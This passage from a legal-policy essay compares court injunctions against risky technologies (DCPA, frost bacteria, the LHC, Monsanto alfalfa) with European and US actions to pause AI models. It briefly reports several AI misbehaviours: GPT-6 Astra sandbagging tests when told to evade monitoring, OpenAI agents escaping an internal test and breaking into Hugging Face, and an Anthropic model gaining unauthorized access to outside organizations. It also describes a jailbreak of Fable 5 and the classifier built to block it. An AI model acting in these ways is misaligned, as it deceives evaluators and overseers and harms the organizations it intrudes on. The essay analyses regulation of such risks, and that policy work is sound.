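Pesticide regulators also have standard tests. They can give animals measured doses, compare the results with a control group and allow a margin for differences between species. Scientists disagreed about the mouse studies, but the EPA had published its assumptions in advance and the manufacturers could contest them. Tests of frontier models change from one model to the next, and unlike a lab animal, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test when testers told it to evade monitoring.

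Recalling an AI model also differs from recalling a pesticide. The EPA can require a manufacturer to show that it has the money and resources to carry out a recall plan, and it let people return leftover DCPA to AMVAC. A developer can switch off a paid AI service more easily than a manufacturer can recall a pesticide, but it cannot recall published weights. A law could forbid anyone in the United States to use a suspended model, as the DCPA order did with the weedkiller, including people whom an ordinary injunction would not bind. Enforcing the ban would still require finding the copies, and the ban would not cover those abroad.

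## Engineered bacteria and the particle collider: suits to stop new science

When the EPA suspended a pesticide, it had already found the product dangerous, and a judge only had to decide whether that finding was reasonable. Private plaintiffs who want to stop a new technology usually have no such finding. In the two disputes below, plaintiffs sued over experiments that the US government had approved or helped pay for, and the judges could not assess the science themselves.

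Both suits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law at issue in the Navy sonar case. NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement. If it isn't sure, it can write a shorter environmental assessment to find out. An agency that has studied the harm properly may still go ahead, because the Act does not forbid harmful projects.

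### The frost bacteria

Some bacteria on the leaves of crops trigger frost damage. In September 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed treating potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria they had altered not to trigger it. They hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones. The scientists needed permission from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and set the rules for genetic engineering at the institutions it funded.

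NIH had relaxed those rules as the science advanced. In 1976 it banned all deliberate releases of engineered organisms. In its impact statement that year, NIH warned that an escaped organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it. In 1978 NIH allowed its director to make exceptions. The director suggested that clearer standards might follow, but by 1985 NIH still had none.

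NIH's advisers first backed the Berkeley proposal by seven votes to five. Some asked about the number of test sites and possible effects on rainfall, and the director postponed approval. The Berkeley scientists then cut the sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the advisers voted 19 to 0 in favor. The director approved the test that June. It would have been the first NIH-approved release to go ahead, because two earlier ones had run into practical problems.

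The Foundation on Economic Trends, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and others sued in September 1983. They had not commented while NIH was considering the proposal. Judge John Sirica stopped the test in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin, and barred NIH from approving any other release.

Sirica applied the four-factor test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He wrote that the court had no "desire, authority, or competence" to speculate about the benefits and hazards of genetic engineering, and that his only task was to decide whether NIH should have prepared an impact statement.

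### What the appeals court found wrong

The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) upheld the order against the Berkeley test. NIH's records dealt with the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, which an adviser had taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. According to that sentence, insects or the wind might carry some bacteria away, but few would survive. NIH never considered what those few might do, although its 1976 statement had identified the spread of such bacteria as a danger.

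The government's lawyers argued that NIH had done the necessary thinking and had only failed to put it in a document called an "Environmental Assessment". Judge Skelly Wright answered that the thinking itself was inadequate. He added that NIH could not simply say the effects were unknown, because under the regulations, great uncertainty is a reason for a fuller study.

The university pointed out that similar bacteria occurred in nature and that chemically altered ones had caused no trouble. But the scientists' proposal had promoted the engineered bacteria as more stable and more competitive than the chemically altered ones. An AI developer could face the same objection if it argued that a new model was safe because the last one had done no harm, while advertising how much more the new one could do.

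The court found a gap that a judge could see by comparing NIH's 1976 warning with the minutes of its 1983 meeting, without knowing any microbiology. It did not say that the bacteria were dangerous.

The court also made irreparable harm much easier to show by treating the lack of an adequate review as a "serious, immediate, and irreparable injury" in itself. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the bacteria would probably cause damage.

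The D.C. Circuit lifted Sirica's ban on other releases because a careful review of each experiment might be enough. It told NIH to at least consider whether to study such releases as a group too.

Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but was much less worried about the bacteria, which he thought were substantially the same as some already living there. He thought the public was "easily frightened" by new experiments and that a single document covering all the environmental issues would ease those fears. He also criticized the foundation for ignoring NIH's invitation to comment and then delaying a "vital experiment". He was right that an earlier objection would probably have led to a better review, but NIH had little need for the foundation to point out the danger, because it had described that danger itself in 1976.

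### The later reviews and the 1987 test

In June 1985 another judge refused to stop NIH from approving releases by private companies, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. By then the EPA was also reviewing altered bacteria under the pesticide law. It gave Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit for a field test. The foundation challenged the permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Hogan held that the permit complied with the pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

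The company sprayed its bacteria on strawberries in California in April 1987. The Berkeley scientists planted their treated potatoes a few days later, almost three years later than planned. The treated potatoes suffered less frost damage than untreated ones, and the scientists found that the bacteria had spread little beyond the plot.

Sirica never predicted that the bacteria would do harm, so this outcome doesn't prove him wrong. But it does show that a judge who looks only at the review will sometimes delay a useful and harmless experiment because the report on it was poor.

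### Monsanto: a poor review does not guarantee an injunction

In 2005 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, lifted its controls on alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The agency had allowed almost 300 field trials over eight years, but it prepared only an environmental assessment. Seed farms and environmental groups sued about eight months later.

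The trial judge accepted that the alfalfa was harmless to people and livestock. But he held that the agency should have prepared a full impact statement, because it had not determined how far the new gene would spread to other farmers' alfalfa or whether the crop would encourage weeds that Roundup could not kill. The plaintiffs had not asked for a preliminary injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) notes that more than 3,000 farmers planted about 220,000 acres in the roughly two years when the crop was free of controls.

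The agency proposed letting farmers continue under conditions, such as minimum distances from ordinary alfalfa and rules for cleaning shared machinery. The judge refused and banned almost all new planting until the impact statement was finished. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, presuming that a court should normally issue an injunction when an agency has violated NEPA.

The Supreme Court reversed 7 to 1. Justice Alito wrote, "No such thumb on the scales is warranted" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases*). The judge had to apply the four factors even though nobody disputed that the agency had broken the law. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (2010), the Court found that none of them justified stopping the agency from partially lifting its controls.

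Gwyn, in an article also titled *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, argues that the Court ignored NEPA's purpose and may have weakened the Act. The concern is reasonable, since a study completed after planting may come too late to prevent the harm. But the Court also had a point, because a judge cannot infer from a missing study how much damage will occur while the agency completes it, or whether milder conditions would prevent that damage.

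The D.C. Circuit's approach to the frost bacteria would be harder to defend today. A judge can no longer assume that an inadequate review justifies an injunction, and *Winter* requires the plaintiff to show that harm is likely. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental review must cover.

Monsanto's Supreme Court victory left its alfalfa blocked until the agency complied with NEPA, according to Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010). The trial judge had also canceled the agency's decision to lift the controls, so Monsanto still needed a new one. The government approved the alfalfa in January 2011.

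Canceling a permit works only if the product needs one. Frontier models do not, so a plaintiff would still need an injunction.

### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. CERN, a laboratory run by European states, built it. In March 2008, before the collider started up, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop it.

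They described three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. It could create a small black hole that swallowed the planet. It could create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it could produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, and set off another runaway reaction. The US government replied with a CERN safety report that found no basis for concern.

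In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* without resolving the scientific dispute. NEPA covers only "major Federal actions", and the collider was a European project. Gillmor found that the United States had paid $531 million toward construction, less than 10% of the cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but said that Congress had not passed NEPA to bring that debate into federal court.

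The collider was already running when the Ninth Circuit affirmed on a different ground in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Anyone who sues in federal court must show an actual or credibly threatened injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could fix. The court held that "[s]peculative fear of future harm" was not enough. It also noted that the lack of an American impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

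Suits in Europe also failed to stop the collider. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed one because CERN has treaty immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused interim measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

A frontier AI case could also end before a court examined the evidence. Private plaintiffs, including the nonprofits that sued AI developers in 2026, must first show that they are entitled to sue and that the law they cite applies. A statute modeled on Section 10(j) would remove much of this difficulty by naming an agency that may sue and the conduct it may ask a court to stop.

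### Why experts may not help the judge

Johnson, a law professor, asks how a judge should have handled the collider case if it had got that far. He first argues that courts can stop conduct merely because it is too risky. His main precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), in which a railroad wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed, saying a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The same court required a much stronger showing of harm in the Michigan hospital case, where no lives were at stake. A judge today would also have to reconcile *Harris Stanley Coal* with *Winter*.

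Under the sliding scale, a plaintiff who fears the end of the world easily wins on the balance of hardships. The case then depends on whether the plaintiff has raised "serious questions", and Johnson doubts that a judge could tell. A hearing may take place ten days after the defendant receives notice, and the main safety paper was so technical that John Ellis, a CERN physicist, seemed to doubt that even physicists from other fields could follow it.

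Judges usually turn to expert witnesses in such cases. But almost every particle physicist's career depended on machines like this one, and the few who opposed it feared it would kill them. Frank Wilczek, one of three physicists who filed a brief in the Hawaii case, had helped write the safety report for an earlier American collider. That work made him well qualified to speak, but he could not be a neutral judge of such reports. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented the physicists on appeal, argued that the plaintiffs' claim lacked credibility.

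The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision tells judges how to screen scientific testimony, and Johnson goes through its main considerations:

- Testing: the only full test of the critics' theory was to run the collider.
- Peer review: the critics had put their papers online, where other physicists examined them, so both sides had faced some scrutiny.
- General acceptance: most physicists rejected the critics' theory, but the lawsuit was about whether those physicists had judged their own risk properly.

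His point about acceptance is slightly overstated. Agreement among people with a shared interest is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders, but it still has some value, especially when a physicist could become famous by proving the others wrong.

AI has the same problem. Many of the people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, and many outside critics have built their careers on warning about AI.

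### Johnson's four questions

Johnson would have the judge leave the physics alone and examine how likely the safety assessment was to be wrong.

He begins with the theory behind the assessment. A judge can find out how new it is and how often it has changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, new theories suggested that CERN's collider might. The next assurance was that any black hole would evaporate at once, but a respected physicist questioned that in 2004. By 2008 CERN relied on a third argument, based partly on the survival of certain dense old stars called white dwarfs.

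The judge would then look for signs of ordinary mistakes. The 2008 argument depended on observations of eight stars, and five of those observations came from a single paper. Two papers on the earlier American collider contained plain errors of reasoning. One team described a one-in-5,000 upper limit on the chance of disaster as "a comfortable margin of error", and revised its paper after the physicist Adrian Kent objected.

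Johnson borrows a formula from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, to show why small errors matter:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Journals in one medical database retract about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. If the report's argument has the same chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about one in 16 million. That is more than 60 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the experts made a mistake.

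Johnson's third question is whether honest people might have deceived themselves. Lawyers could question scientists under oath about doubts they had kept quiet, or about pressure to meet a schedule. Johnson mentions a talk in which Ellis asked anyone who thought the black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. One joke is weak evidence of pressure, but testimony might provide stronger evidence.

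Finally, a panel of CERN's own people wrote the assessment. The panel relied on a paper by one CERN physicist and another who was about to become a visitor there. Johnson says a drug company would cause a scandal if it tried to sell a medicine on the basis of a similar assessment.

He thought a disaster was very unlikely, but he wanted a court to hear the evidence before deciding whether to stop the collider. He did not conclude that a judge should have stopped it.

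### The trouble with judging the experts

Almost any ambitious project would do badly on these questions, because its theory is new and the people who understand it helped to build it and want it to succeed. Johnson warns that too much skepticism would let objectors stop any research that a layperson cannot follow. He says judges should be selective, but not how bad the answers must be before a judge issues an order.

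A judge who learns that a safety report was hurried and biased can raise the formula's estimate that the report's argument is flawed. But the judge still can't estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because a machine can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is bad. The example's figure of one in 1,000 for that chance was invented, and replacing it with a real one would require the physics that the method is supposed to avoid.

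The method could also penalize candor. Johnson quotes physicists who admitted how little they knew about gravity at very small scales to challenge CERN's confidence. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could hide its abilities when testers told it to. If judges treated every such admission as grounds for a pause, developers would have reason to publish less.

These objections are strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause. A judge who finds an assessment unreliable can order a better one without prejudging its findings. Kent, the physicist who found the errors, proposed that experts with no stake in an experiment debate its risks well in advance. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, suggested appointing one team to assess the danger objectively and a second to argue that the experiment was unsafe.

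### Judging the review instead of the danger

In an AI case, a judge could ask, much as the D.C. Circuit did in 1985, whether the developer had dealt with the dangers it had itself identified. For Astra, the judge would check whether OpenAI had explained why its capability tests were still reliable when the model could deliberately do badly on them. A judge could find that an explanation was missing without knowing whether the model was safe.

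Judges would find it harder to assess a wrong explanation than to notice a missing one. NIH had written one sentence about the spread of the bacteria, whereas CERN had a long technical paper. A developer that knew what judges looked for could address every listed danger at length and still rely on poor tests. The experts reviewing the safety claim would have to find that out.

A judge also needs a legal standard for judging the review. NEPA supplied one for NIH, and it applied to the university only because the Berkeley test needed NIH's approval. NEPA does not require a private company to study the effects of its own product, so Congress would have to specify what a safety claim must cover and make it unlawful to release a model without an adequate one. After *Monsanto*, Congress would also have to state that a serious gap in the claim is enough for a temporary pause. Otherwise, the agency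 would still have to prove that harm was likely.

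## European interim orders against AI services

The suit against the collider failed partly because the plaintiffs relied on a law that did not cover a European project, but European regulators have laws that apply to AI services. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU and use their personal data, and regulators can restrict that use while they investigate. Competition authorities can also issue interim orders.

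| Case | Legal basis | What the authority had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's Grok, Ireland, 2024 | Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | An urgent need to protect people's data rights | X agreed to stop two days after the first hearing; no order |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Article 58 of the GDPR | A breach of the GDPR | Service blocked for four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Article 58 of the GDPR | A breach of the GDPR | Order two days after the first inquiry; website stayed reachable |
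| Meta's WhatsApp, EU, 2026 | Regulation 1/2003 | An apparent infringement and urgency | Order after six months to restore rivals' free access |

### Ireland's application against X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads GDPR enforcement against X (formerly Twitter) because X runs its European business from Dublin. In May 2024, X began training its AI chatbot, Grok, on European users' public posts. The commission asked X to stop, or at least to delay the next version of Grok, which the commission expected in August. X refused, and the commission went to the High Court on August 6, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024).

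The commission relied for the first time on Section 134 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (Revised Acts, 2018). Normally the commission notifies the company and tells the court that there is "an urgent need to act" until the commission can take further steps. The court may then make "any order that it considers appropriate", including one that suspends the use of the data for a fixed period or until a particular event. If the commission thinks the use must stop immediately, it can apply without the company present, using a sworn statement. An order made that way lasts at most seven working days.

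The arrangement closely resembles Section 10(j), but the Irish commission doesn't have to issue a complaint first, and Section 134 does not specify how strong its case must be. After *Starbucks*, an American court would probably apply the four-factor test if a statute left this open. The High Court never had to choose a standard because X backed down.

At a hearing on August 8, X asked for more time to respond. It called the orders "draconian", said they might prevent it from offering accounts in Europe at all, and said it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. Justice Leonie Reynolds was reluctant to wait. X had not introduced a dedicated opt-out until mid-July, two months after it started using the posts, and it had admitted that a technical mistake kept the opt-out from reaching everyone immediately. She would adjourn the case only if X gave "a certain form of undertaking"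 (a formal promise to the court), according to RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data*. X promised that, starting the next morning, it would stop using posts from May 7 to August 1.

On September 4, X made the promise permanent, and its lawyer said the company had already deleted the data. The judge closed the case without making any order, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

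Reynolds could judge the urgency from a few dates and X's own letters, without understanding how Grok worked. An AI regulator could make a similar case against a developer that admitted launching a model before a promised safeguard was ready. The case would be much harder to make if the developer had installed the safeguard and the two sides disagreed about whether it was good enough.

Her bargain with X would carry over more easily to frontier AI releases. A court could give a developer several weeks to answer a regulator's evidence, provided the developer held the model back in the meantime.

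The terms announced in court covered the posts but did not mention the next version of Grok or any model that X had already trained on them. No one ruled on whether X had broken the law. On the day the case closed, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the board of European privacy regulators for a general opinion on personal data in AI models. The Data Protection Commission did not open a formal inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully until April 2025, eight months after it told a judge that the matter was urgent.

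### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT without going to court. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national regulator temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante's president used this power on March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

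The president issued the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. The Garante's other members had to ratify the order at a meeting within 30 days or it would lapse, and they did so on April 8. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the findings. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for using the data in training. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

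According to the translation in Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), the president relied on media reports and the authority's own check of the service. While the investigation was still at a preliminary stage, he concluded that OpenAI was breaking the law. He did not weigh the harm a ban would do to OpenAI or its Italian users. OpenAI had 20 days to respond, but the ban took effect as soon as the company received the order. Even under the reasonable-cause test, an American employer could argue its side to a judge before an injunction began.

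OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate. The two sides met by video on April 5, and six days later the Garante set nine conditions, which appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to get the ban lifted:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models;
- show that notice to Italian users before they signed up or returned;
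- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from others;
- let users object to training on what they typed into ChatGPT;
- let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training;
- ask Italian users for their age and keep out those who said they were minors.

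OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for proper age checks by May 31.

*ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. The ban was short because the Garante told OpenAI exactly what to do, which was mostly to add notices and forms to a website. The Garante did not insist that ChatGPT stop making false statements about people, which OpenAI could not have achieved in three weeks. A regulator could end a pause on a frontier model just as quickly if the developer only had to add a safeguard that was easy to check, but not if the model itself had to change.

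### What became of the fine

The Garante's investigation continued for 18 months after the ban ended. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurer's guarantee for the full amount, which, unlike an American bond, protected the regulator.

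A year later, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and on February 15, 2024, the Irish regulator recognized it as the company's base in the EU. The GDPR gives one national authority the lead in cross-border cases, so the judge held that the Garante should have handed its case to Ireland. The Garante had opened the penalty proceedings three weeks before the Irish recognition. It argued that it could still punish violations completed before the recognition, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those violations differently.

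ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) points out that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR. The emergency ban had already changed how ChatGPT worked in Italy, and three years later the Garante had no valid final decision to support it. An American statute could avoid this outcome by requiring the body that starts reviewing a safety claim to keep the case even if the developer reorganizes.

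### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. The Garante asked DeepSeek for information on January 28. DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante banned it from using Italians' data.

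The Garante found that the GDPR applied because DeepSeek's website was still available to Italians. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists violations including a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of user data in China, the lack of an EU representative and an inadequate reply to the Garante's questions. The Garante called the ban "definitive" even though it acted urgently, before finishing its investigation. It also dated DeepSeek's privacy policy December 5, 2025, ten months after the order, an error that suggests it was working quickly.

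Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that, despite the ban, Italians who already had the app could still use it and the website stayed up. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site, because Italian law allowed such blocking for pirated football and illegal betting but not for privacy violations. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, and a ban on the company's use of personal data could not stop other people from running their own copies.

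Italy's competition authority, which also handles consumer protection, got further than the Garante by negotiating. In January 2026, a year after the Garante's "definitive" ban, it closed an investigation into whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek agreed to show its Italian users warnings in Italian and to try to reduce the errors, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The company had to report on its progress within 120 days and could be fined up to €10 million if it failed to make the changes.

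OpenAI and X had reasons to cooperate that DeepSeek lacked, because both did business openly in Europe and X had an office there. For the same reason, a US court order would work well against OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would do little to stop a foreign developer with no American staff or assets.

### Meta and the prima facie standard

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the bloc's competition law and can order interim measures during an antitrust investigation. To do so, it must show a prima facie infringement, meaning that the company appears at first sight to be breaking the law. It must also show that the case is urgent because waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition.

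In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude companies whose main product there was an AI assistant. The change applied to new assistants from October 15 and to existing ones from January 15, 2026. After that, people could use only Meta's own assistant on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority opened proceedings on interim measures in November and imposed them in December. The Commission opened its own investigation, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, on December 4, according to the technology news site Verdict. In February the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures and gave the company a chance to reply.

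Meta readmitted rival assistants in March but charged them a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, as Houthoff's *A rare show of force* explains, and sent Meta a second set of objections in April. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access. Meta had five working days to comply and must keep to the old terms until the Commission's final decision, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*.

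The two requirements roughly match the first two of the four American factors. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes the burden of proof as fairly high, although "prima facie" may sound as lenient as "reasonable cause". The Commission's record supports that description. The EU courts recognized its power to order interim measures in 1980, but the Commission used that power only once between the 2003 regulation that codified it and the Meta case, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*.

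The Commission also had an easier harm to prove than an AI safety regulator would, because Meta had already excluded its rivals. Even so, the order came six months after the investigation began and almost five months after the last rivals lost free access. A frontier model could be out of date after that long.

Meta's fee also suggests that a developer facing a pause could slow a regulator down by making a small change to its model and arguing that the regulator had to start again. The Commission dealt with the fee by looking at the effect of the new terms, but it still had to send new objections and consider Meta's reply.

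### What the AI Act allows

None of these orders rested on a model's dangerous capabilities. The Italian and Irish cases were about personal data, and the Commission's order protected AI companies from a competitor. The Garante's concern about children came closest, but it was about unsuitable answers and the lack of age checks. In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into sexualized images, some involving children, that people had apparently made with Grok, but it did not announce an interim order.

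The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers that cover dangerous capabilities. These powers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement.

Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

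Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to meet its obligations under the Act, or to restrict its model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation under Article 92 raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce that risk. Before the Commission requires any of these measures, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises in those talks binding. A developer that ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

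Article 93 ties risk reduction to the results of an evaluation, but it sets no separate evidence test for withdrawing a model. The Commission need only consider withdrawal "necessary and appropriate", though a developer could challenge the decision in the EU courts. The article also doesn't describe a temporary hold that ends when experts rule. The Commission could restrict a model and lift the restriction later, but it would have to set the end point itself.

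These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

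He was responding to a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face. That break-in and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, also prompted lawsuits in the United States. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent requests covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

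*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that developers put on the EU market, while the OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test. If the Act doesn't reach internal use, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model from customers but not stop its developer from running it internally.

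*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November. Insufficient documents are one ground for an evaluation under Article 92, so the natural next step would be for the Commission to test the models itself. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before a launch. To hold back a new model, the Commission would have to act on evidence it already had or persuade the developer to wait while it gathered more.

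## Government action against Anthropic in 2026, with and without a court

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two frontier models three days after their launch. The government used export controls, not a law written for AI, and no judge was involved. In March, a federal judge had blocked a different government action against Anthropic after both sides presented their evidence.

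### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending software against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for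 everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Export controls let the government require a license before certain technology reaches foreigners, including foreign nationals who use it inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The powers were quick to use but poorly suited to the problem, because if the danger was that a hacker could get around Fable 5's safeguards, an American hacker could do it too.

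### The evidence and Anthropic's answer

The letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

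Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak was minor. It had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and said Amazon's method had unblocked only requests within that margin. A "universal" jailbreak would be far more serious because it would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but nobody had found one. The company said that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, no developer could release a new model.

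If Anthropic's tests were right, its case was strong, because switching off Fable 5 would not have kept these abilities from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and no independent body ruled on them. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's case, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

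The government had also helped test those safeguards before the launch. An agency with a legal deadline for objecting would have had to raise any doubts then. It would still have needed some power to act later, since someone may discover a jailbreak after a model is on sale.

### What the stop cost and how it ended

Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost that service or had to switch to another model. More than 150 organizations had recently gained access to Mythos, and many were using it to look for flaws in their systems.

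On June 14, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". They also said no real risk justified the ban. The executives were well placed to judge how it harmed their own security teams, but less able to judge the risk, because the government had not published its evidence.

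The government lifted the ban in two steps. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing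 the model’s return*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No US statute required that approval.

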